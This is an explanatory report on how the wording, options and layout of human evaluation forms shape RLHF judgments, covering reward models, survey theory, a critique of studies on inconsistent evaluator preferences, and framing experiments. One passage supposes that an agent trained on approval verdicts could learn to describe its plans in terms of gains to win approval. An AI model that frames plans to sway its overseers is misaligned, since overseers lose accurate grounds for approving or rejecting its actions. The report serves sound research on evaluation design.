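# How Question Format Shapes Human Judgments of AI Outputs and Plans

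## What does it mean to ask a person to judge an AI's work?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A person might read two chatbot answers and pick the better one, score a single answer from 1 to 7, or mark it as harmful. Developers use these judgments to train models, test them and decide whether a model may go ahead with a plan. This report uses the term *evaluators* for the people who make these judgments; researchers often call them raters, annotators or labelers.

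An *elicitation format* is everything about how someone asks for a judgment, including the wording of the question, the response options, the screen layout, the order of the items, the information evaluators see and when they answer. Survey researchers have known for decades that such details can change the answers to opinion polls. There is less evidence about how they affect judgments of AI work. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to a screen affect what its users do.

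### From one click to a trained model

The best-known use of these judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what a predictor of human judgments scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they said which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. An answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior with no obvious scoring rule that someone could write by hand.

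Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose text model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screening them partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Suppose the task is to summarize a news article about parrots. The evaluator sees the instruction next to one model-written summary and gives the summary an *absolute rating*, a score for one output on its own, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The evaluator then answers yes/no questions, such as whether the summary contains violent content or gives harmful advice. After doing this for every summary, the evaluator ranks them from best to worst, four to nine at a time, with ties allowed.

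The ranking is the part that goes into training. Ouyang and colleagues split each one into *pairwise comparisons*, choices of the better of two outputs, so that four summaries yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, and they threw out the ties. They then trained a *reward model* on the pairs. This is a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an output and gives back one number, the reward *r*, as a prediction of how highly people would judge that output. What connects the number to the clicks is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper:

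P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that an evaluator will choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

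During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. Only the gap between the two scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption limits the predicted probability to at most 95%, however wide the gap.

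The formula has no term for how the question was asked, and the reward model receives only the prompt and the output. If 73% of evaluators choose summary A, the fitted gap is one point, whether they all chose A because it is better or some chose it because of how the form presents it. Either way, the reward model attributes the whole gap to A's text. Random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that are consistently in the same direction become part of what the reward model learns.

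In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for straying far from where it started. No person judges anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues then evaluated the resulting model, InstructGPT, by human judgment, which they again collected through the same kind of form. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, 85% of the time, and they preferred even a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

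Practice has changed since then, though the changes matter less than one might expect. Lambert reports that developers now commonly ask for graded comparisons, such as on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but often reduce the grades to a win or loss before training. Some newer methods train on the comparisons without a reward model. Developers also use AI systems to produce some of the judgments, but the proportion of human to AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public.

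### Where else the judgments go, and what the format includes

Evaluators also test finished models. Ouyang and colleagues had them score outputs from 1 to 7 and choose between competing outputs, and the public website Arena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between two answers. Evaluators rate harm too, as when Ouyang and colleagues had them score the toxicity of text from 0 to 2. And now that models have begun to act for their users, people approve or reject plans. For example, a coding agent proposes to restructure a database, and someone clicks yes or no before it starts. A plan is harder to judge than a summary because most of what matters about it hasn't happened yet.

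Each of these tasks has a format, whether or not anybody designed it with care. The two RLHF studies made quite different choices:

| Part of the format | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A task description of one or two sentences | Several pages of instructions, revised during the project |
| Response options | One clip, the other, equal, or can't compare | 1–7 score, yes/no flags, ranking with ties |
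| Layout | Two clips per question | One output at a time, then all of them together |
| Order | Mostly pairs on which the reward predictors disagreed | Scores and flags first, ranking last |
| Information shown | One or two seconds of behavior | The user's prompt and the outputs |
| Timing | Within seconds of viewing | On reading, before anyone had used the output |

### How people arrive at an answer

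In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that AI researchers were neglecting the human half of this process. If people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, researchers would only have to get the machine learning right. People don't, and the two expected the quality of answers to depend on how the questions were asked. For example, people might answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less accurately than the same question asked in light of a particular argument. Irving and Askell proposed experiments without AI, in which people play the part of the machine, to learn how good untrained judges are, whether training helps, and which kinds of question people answer well. In the announcement on OpenAI's website, they added that the company was hiring full-time social scientists for this work.

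*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) introduces AI researchers to an existing theory from survey methodology, the study of how to collect answers from people. According to this theory, a person who answers a question carefully goes through four steps, and the answer can go wrong at any of them.

1. Understand the question. Irving and Askell ran an informal debate in which two experts argued over a problem in computer science, one of them honestly and one not, before a layperson. The layperson picked the liar, having misunderstood what the question was. The honest expert never noticed and so never corrected it. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions.
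2. Recall what is relevant. An evaluator who checks a summary for invented details has to remember the article, or go back to it. A detail that has slipped from memory is one that the summary can get wrong unnoticed.
3. Judge, by putting the recalled material together. InstructGPT's final instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, except where one output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes are low. That is a good deal to weigh for each pair of answers.
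4. Report the judgment on the form. On the toxicity scale, a score of 1 covered text that is "slightly toxic" and also text that some people could consider toxic. One evaluator's 1 may be a mild opinion of the evaluator's own, and another's may be a guess about strangers.

People also return to earlier steps. An evaluator who reaches the box for "gives harmful advice" may reread the output with that in mind and notice something new. In that case, the response options have changed what the evaluator was judging.

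All this takes effort, and many people settle for an acceptable answer instead of working toward the best one. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*. Eckman and colleagues collect the evidence from surveys. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents skip some of the options in "select all that apply" questions. Many don't read instructions. Some say yes whatever the question, or choose the same position in every row of a grid, and some learn to answer "no" when "yes" would lead to more questions.

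For an evaluator of AI, satisficing might mean reading only the first paragraph of two long answers and choosing between them on that basis. Lambert lists the outsized effect of an answer's opening on evaluators' choices among the known flaws of preference data, though laziness may not be its only cause. The yes/no questions in the InstructGPT form also look vulnerable to satisficing. Most of the harms they covered were so rare that Ouyang and colleagues could not detect differences between models on them. An evaluator who clicked "no" on every question would have been right nearly every time and hard to distinguish from a careful one.

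Eckman and colleagues acknowledge differences between surveys and AI evaluation that may limit how far survey findings carry over. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and then ends. An evaluator answers much the same question about one item after another, often for as long as he or she wants to continue. Survey researchers want to estimate what share of a population holds an opinion, whereas AI developers want patterns that predict how people will judge new outputs. The two tasks are most alike when the question is one of opinion, such as which of two answers is more helpful. Survey respondents often have no existing opinion on such questions and form one on the spot, based on the question and its context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that people judging AI do the same. Until someone has run the same experiment on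 evaluators, a survey result is best treated as a good hypothesis about them.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same evaluator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *Validity* is the degree to which an answer measures what the person asking wants to measure. Answers can be reliable without being valid. For example, an evaluator who cannot program might be asked which of two pieces of code is correct and always pick the longer one. The evaluator would make the same choice a month later, so the answers are perfectly reliable, but they give the developer almost no information about correctness.

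While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told evaluators to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, they told evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said were what they really cared about. If one output fully complied with a dangerous request and another declined, a conscientious evaluator would favor the first under the training instructions and the second under the test instructions, and could do so every time. The training verdict would therefore be reliable, but by the researchers' own account it would not measure what they most wanted to know. They chose to prioritize helpfulness in training because a model that learns to refuse may refuse too much, a problem they left to later work.

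Developers more often report how far different evaluators agree with one another, which is neither reliability in this sense nor validity. InstructGPT's training evaluators agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random between two options. Evaluators may agree because they have all missed the same fluent falsehood. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their evaluators had not written the prompts, and so might agree on an intention that the user never had.

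Making a question easier to answer can make the answers less valid. Ouyang and colleagues first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what people would do with the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class. The narrower questions are probably easier to answer the same way twice, though the study gives no repeat measurements. They also leave out any harm that isn't on the list.

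Validity also depends on what the developer wants the judgment for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers seldom make this clear. Evaluators may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for. "Which best fits company policy?" suits that role. They may be witnesses, whose answers are evidence about the facts or about what a community thinks, as in "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Or they may be something like a small legislature, with the authority to decide how a system should behave, and the question is then whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. One person could answer these three questions differently about the same output without being inconsistent. Disagreement between evaluators is an error if they are standing in for the designers, but an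 accurate result if they represent a divided public.

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) takes the comparison with surveys furthest. It describes RLHF as survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and also as content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. The paper finds that RLHF falls short of several established survey standards, including construct validity (whether a question captures the concept it names) and the definition of the population whose views it should represent. Developers tell evaluators in advance what counts as good, then filter out or average away much of the remaining disagreement. These findings are based on OpenAI's published reports and product documents since 2017, so they partly reflect what the company discloses, and its unpublished practice could be better or worse. Outsiders have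 little other evidence. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

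## Do evaluators hold stable opinions before they are asked?

RLHF relies on the assumption that evaluators prefer one answer to another and that their clicks record this preference. Suppose three people mark a chatbot's explanation of a tax form as "helpful". Ana has no opinion and clicks yes because she has to answer. Ben forms his opinion while reading the question. He says yes because he is in a hurry and the explanation is short, but he would have said no if the previous question had been about accuracy. Chloe has a firm opinion, but she takes "helpful" to mean "polite". The developer receives three identical answers and cannot tell that they mean different things.

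### Guessing, improvising and misreading

Ana's answer is a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The idea comes from political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, but switches in one direction almost exactly balanced those in the other, so the totals hardly moved. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers would have correlated less over four years than over two. At a constant rate of change, for example, a two-year correlation of 0.4 would imply a four-year correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But the four-year correlations were typically as high as the two-year ones.

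Converse's explanation was that some people had real opinions and kept them, while the rest guessed afresh each time. On a yes/no question, a guesser repeats the earlier answer half the time, so under this model, if 30% of people switch sides, about 60% are guessing. The model is extreme because it leaves out people with weak leanings. Vague questions could also make people with real opinions switch.

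Guessing shrinks the lead that a reward model learns for the preferred output. If 90% of the evaluators with an opinion prefer summary A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of about 2.2 points. If 40% of all evaluators have no opinion and guess at random, A's share of the choices falls to 74% and its lead to about 1.0.

Ben's answer is a *constructed preference*, meaning that he formed it while answering, from whatever the question and the setting brought to mind. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) summarized two decades of psychological research in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced different answers, and sometimes reversed how people ranked the options. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the procedure. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature, that forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology.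 A constructed preference still carries some information, and Ben's yes is good evidence that the explanation is quick to read. But a form that made every evaluator think about speed would bias them all in the same direction.

Chloe's problem, a different reading of the criterion, is the hardest to spot. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. They deliberately didn't define a good answer. In 40 cases, two or more people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. When a model answered "yes" to "Does God exist?", three people scored it 71, 17 and 17. They may have disagreed about God, or only about whether one word is an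 adequate reply.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides some weaker evidence that people interpret broad criteria differently. Evaluators used five-point scales to rate how similar two AI responses were. Two evaluators' ratings were within one point of each other 84.1% of the time for similarity of form, 81.5% for meaning and 78.1% for overall similarity, where each person had to decide how much form and meaning should count. These differences are small, and two people choosing at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

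The developer needs a different remedy for each of the three evaluators. The developer should let Ana say "can't judge" and leave her answer out of the training data, because rewording the question won't give her an opinion she doesn't have. Ben needs a question that tells him what to weigh, or separate questions about speed and accuracy. Chloe needs a definition of "helpful", preferably with examples. An interviewer could quickly find the problem with her answers by asking how she understood the question. Asking her the same question again next week would not expose it, because her answers are reliable.

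### Ghafouri and colleagues' study

Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), looked for these problems in existing judgments of AI. They used PRISM and *PluriHarms*, two of the few datasets in which one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. People used their own values to rate anything in between. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts to study disagreement.

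Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They kept pairs of prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

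They then classified the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical by likely cause. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Diagnosis | Cases | Average gap | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
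| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A normal reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out of training |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A model that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | Fix the form or the task |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A model that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Give the person time to think |

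They reasoned that the Kanye reply can be seen as either balanced or evasive, and that the evaluator may have used a different standard each time. They couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores for the "Hello" reply.

In PluriHarms, the 673 ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a similar request with different technical terms at 0. The researchers considered one prompt clearly worse in each of the other four pairs, but in 7.9% of the paired ratings, that prompt scored more than 15 points lower than the other. They attributed the large gaps to constructed preferences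 and the reversals to non-attitudes.

Finally, they asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

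A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme does not help predict how the person will rate it. People with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding the inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdicts too lenient, not just noisier.

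### How well the numbers hold up

Many of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM were not true repeats. Almost all had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The appendix tries other similarity cutoffs, and its numbers don't match the main text. At the same cutoff of 0.9, the appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, while the main text counts 683, with 20% inconsistent. The appendix's rate also barely changes between cutoffs of 0.6 and 1.0, which is odd if the software is finding repeated questions. One possible explanation is that the larger pool includes different models' answers to a single prompt. PRISM evaluators saw up to four such answers at the start of each of 8,011 conversations, which makes up to 48,066 pairs, and they had good reason to score better answers higher.

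The study claims that the typical PRISM evaluator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. But its appendix mentions that in earlier drafts, only 26.55% of PRISM evaluators showed any inconsistency. If that figure is right, the typical evaluator showed none, and the 56% probably comes from the larger pool.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose them for being inconsistent, as their appendix acknowledges. Kirk and colleagues examined a different set of 44 cases, not selected for disagreement, in which one person rated identical answers to a prompt. The median gap between ratings was 1 point, the average was 5.8, and three-quarters of the gaps were 6.25 points or less. But the identical answers mostly appeared together, so people could match the sliders by eye. The small gaps are therefore better evidence of how precisely people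 use a slider than of whether their opinions last.

Ghafouri and colleagues say their repeated ratings come from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful for many of them. After the first turn of a conversation, each screen showed two answers from the same model, and these could be identical. One person thanked a model for its advice and scored two copies of the same long reply about investing money at 100 and 50. The copies were probably shown side by side. A score of 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that the study prints. Since 50 is close to the middle of the scale, some of these evaluators may not have moved the second slider, if it started there. The "Hello" scores must have come from at least two screens, because no screen showed three answers from one model, but one of those scores is also 50.

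The classification is a matter of judgment. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, and none of those on subjective, value-laden or creative content were. Ghafouri and colleagues had used the type of content to decide on the category, so some such pattern was bound to appear, though they take it as support for their categories. The small number of cases involving contested values, 4 of 44, is more informative. The study's PRISM cases are mostly about greetings, facts and matters of taste, yet its abstract warns that these failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment. The version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, under the title *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, has a more cautious abstract, which says that the usual assumption about preferences deserves systematic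 examination.

The PluriHarms count has a more serious flaw. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was worse, so a careful evaluator should have given the two different scores. The headline figure of 240 inconsistencies appears to include all 106 cases in which people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. (The main text and the appendix define the categories for these pairs differently, but only the appendix's definition is compatible with a total of 240.) The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, but one researcher decided what counted as equivalent, and the decisions are debatable. In one pair, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". The study's own rule is that a stated safety purpose should lower the harm score, so the two are not quite equivalent. A follow-up survey with minor wording changes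 found gaps of 15 points or more in two of 15 participants (about 13%).

The 18.6% figure also looks too high. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five evaluators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of evaluators, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%. The abstract also says that filtering out inconsistent evaluators shifts the average rating by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average about half as far. PluriHarms also has many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, so an ordinary dataset would probably show fewer changes.

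The link between consistency and harshness may come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose two people rate five prompts about harm to children, and one gives 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100 while the other gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. If each person's ratings have an overall variance of 900, the first person's ratio is 0.004 and the second's is 0.5. The harsher person looks far more consistent because the scale stops at 100, yet both might give the same scores again next week. The appendix partly addresses this, since dividing by each person's own variance corrects for someone who rates everything near 100, but not for someone who uses the whole scale and gives every prompt on a grave theme the top score. Even without a ceiling, people who distinguish mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme would look less consistent. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that unstable opinions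 make evaluators lenient.

### Inattention, noise and averages

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they vary with content and wording. However, they give no separate figures for those people, and carelessness would explain some of the PRISM cases well, especially the 50s and the high scores for models that only repeated the question. Carelessness and non-attitudes are also hard to separate, because someone with no opinion about a greeting has little reason to rate it carefully. Higher pay or more time might help a careless evaluator who has an opinion, but would not help one who has none.

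Another reply is that statisticians can model the noise. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, and newer models estimate how reliable each person is or how hard each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a single measure of noise combines uninformative answers with answers that are informative only under a particular framing. Their argument seems right, though it applies more to constructed preferences than to guesses. A model that estimates the share of guesses for each item could handle greetings quite well. But if every evaluator saw the same wording, no model could estimate the wording's effect from the data.

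Averaging judgments across evaluators can cancel out individual errors and give a stable result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its evaluators' judgments into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. But both halves used the same interface, so any bias it caused would appear in both and increase their agreement.

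When people scored equivalent PluriHarms prompts differently, the group average sometimes stayed nearly the same and sometimes changed. On the two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the group averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences canceled out. On the two reactor prompts, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording, or some real difference between the requests, shifted many people's scores in the same direction, so a larger group would not have removed the gap.

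### Where opinions are likely to be stable

To find out whether a preference lasts, researchers have to ask again after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this on a small scale for chatbot answers that draw on stored information about a user. Evaluators compared two answers side by side and rated either A or B "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when the original preference was slight and 74% (34 of 46) for the rest. By Converse's arithmetic, a 68% repeat rate would mean that 64% of the answers were guesses. That overestimates guessing here, because some people will have switched only to "about the same".

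With ten people, the difference between 59% and 74% could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers used only the "much better" judgments when they later tested models. Other developers who already collect graded comparisons could do the same with little extra work. However, they would lose the comparisons between answers of similar quality, which are common when both models are good.

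Opinions also seem steadier when one consideration is enough to decide the answer. PluriHarms included two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Each averaged 6.2 out of 100 for harm, and 89% of people gave the two questions scores within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor prompts.

People's ratings are far from random, even on borderline prompts. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 PluriHarms prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was shown the group's average ratings instead. If people had been guessing, their own ratings would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may come from habits such as favoring the top of the scale, but it is hard to explain unless many of these evaluators already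 had leanings of their own when they were asked.

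## How much does the wording of the question change the verdict?

The two reactor requests in PluriHarms may have differed in substance as well as in wording. Experiments on *framing* avoid this problem by giving everyone the same facts in different words. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive the month after an operation, or that 10% die within it. The two statements are equivalent, but the first sounds more reassuring.

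### The same facts as gains or losses

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first program, and only 22% chose it.

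The framing effect has held up well in replications. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists four repeats of work from the 1981 paper, all successful. One found the disease effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. Klein and colleagues' *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychology experiments, including one on gain and loss framing, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the 13 effects, including framing, replicated consistently. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, which is relevant here because many evaluators work online.

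Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions say the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. When the psychologist David Mandel added the word "exactly", the two groups were only 16 points apart, with 59% and 43% choosing the certain option. But Mandel had about 38 people per version, and when Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated the test with about 98 per version, it found a strong effect even with "exactly" included. The original wording is also incomplete, since it doesn't mention what happens to the other 400 people. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports an effect even when the descriptions leave nothing out, although the effect's size and direction depend on how the options are described.

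The typical effect is probably smaller than the disease problem suggests. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 people. The average difference between people who saw positive and negative descriptions was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.50 would turn an even split on a yes/no question into about 71% to 29%, and an effect of 0.22 would turn it into about 60% to 40%. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* cites some studies that found no significant difference between asking about survival and asking about mortality, and others that found a small one.

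None of these people were judging AI, but the findings seem most likely to carry over to the approval of plans. An agent proposing to move a company's customer records to a new database could write either that the move will preserve 90% of the records or that it will lose 10%. If evaluators approved the plan more often when they read the first description, training on their verdicts would teach the agent to describe its plans in terms of gains. The developer couldn't prevent this by wording the approval question carefully, because the agent writes the description.

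Requiring the agent to give both figures doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only the survival figures or both sets of figures were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only the mortality figures. Another approach is to change what people think about first. According to *query theory*, people consider the reasons for and against an option one after the other. The frame determines which side they start with, and they think of more reasons on that side. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order in which people list their thoughts reduced the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. An approval form could therefore ask for reasons against a plan before reasons for it. That might make evaluators too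 negative about neutrally described plans, so a developer would have to test it.

### Better outcomes or better decisions?

A developer can also ask people to judge something different. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the question could bring people's choices closer to the learning algorithm's assumptions about them. Their evaluators compared short paths in a driving game.

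Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. The reward collected within a clip is its *partial return*. But people may instead look at whether the agent is playing well. *Regret* measures this as a loss against the best possible play:

regret = best possible score from the start − (reward within the clip + best possible score from where the clip ends)

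Suppose a vehicle pays 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gets 50 points for reaching its goal. It starts five moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A picks up two coins but leads away from the goal, and path B heads straight for it. (To keep the sums simple, assume that the vehicle can collect each coin only once and that there are no others.)

| | Path A | Path B |
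|---|---|---|
| Moves | 3 | 3 |
| Coins | 2 | 0 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 8 moves | 2 moves |
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible score from there | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Path A's partial return is 2 points higher than path B's, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator who goes by partial return would choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. But path B's regret is 4 points lower, so an evaluator who goes by regret would choose A with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4)), or about 0.02.

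If evaluators judge by regret but the algorithm treats their choices as based on partial return, it will misinterpret their preference for B. Both paths take three moves, and the only difference in what the vehicle collected is A's two coins, so the algorithm will infer that people dislike coins.

### What the three questions did

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught people the rules and had them play. The real game also had roadblocks, brick roads that took away extra points, and sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50 points. People then compared 50 pairs of paths, most of them three moves long. This was a *split-ballot experiment*, in which evaluators are randomly assigned different versions of a question about the same items. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favor partial return, and a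 third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favor regret. The researchers had chosen these questions by voting among themselves, and rejected others such as "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

Asking about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect. People asked this question chose the path with the higher partial return 65.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people asked only which path they preferred. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect, because people asked only for their preference were already judging the driving more than the score. They chose the path with lower regret 69.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for people asked about decision-making. The vehicle's position at the end of the path also seemed to influence people asked about immediate outcomes, so the wording did not make them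 ignore the future.

Each group had only nine people. If two of the nine had counted points on every pair and the other seven had answered like the comparison group, the figure for partial return would have risen to 64.8%, enough to account for nearly the whole effect. The significance tests treat the choices as independent, although each person made about 50, so they probably overstate the result's certainty. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, for failing a test of the rules or for preferring a path that ended in a sheep. The remaining participants understood the game well, and the effect on more confused evaluators could be larger or smaller.

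A follow-up added chance to the game. A vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another one at random, so a good decision could still leave it farther from the goal. Ten people per group answered the plain question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last question was meant to make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up, including the effects of luck. It did not significantly shift their choices toward that standard, but it did significantly shift them toward the regret standard, which leaves luck out. People who were asked about decision-making chose the path with the better decisions slightly less often than the comparison group (61.2% against 65.9%), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

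The researchers could not reliably predict how their wording would affect people's judgments, even in a game whose rules they had written. A developer who asks which answer is "more helpful" is in a weaker position because they have no exact score to check the answers against.

### Training and extra information

Other interventions changed people's choices more than the wording did. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to work out either a path's partial return, which they called the "score so far", or its "biggest possible final score". The second measure ranks paths from the same starting point in the same order as regret does. People practiced on pairs of paths and were told whether they had chosen correctly. In another experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it.

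Each cell in the table gives the share of choices that matched the statistic, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers steered toward the statistic.

| Intervention | People per group | Matching partial return | Matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
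| Statistic on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

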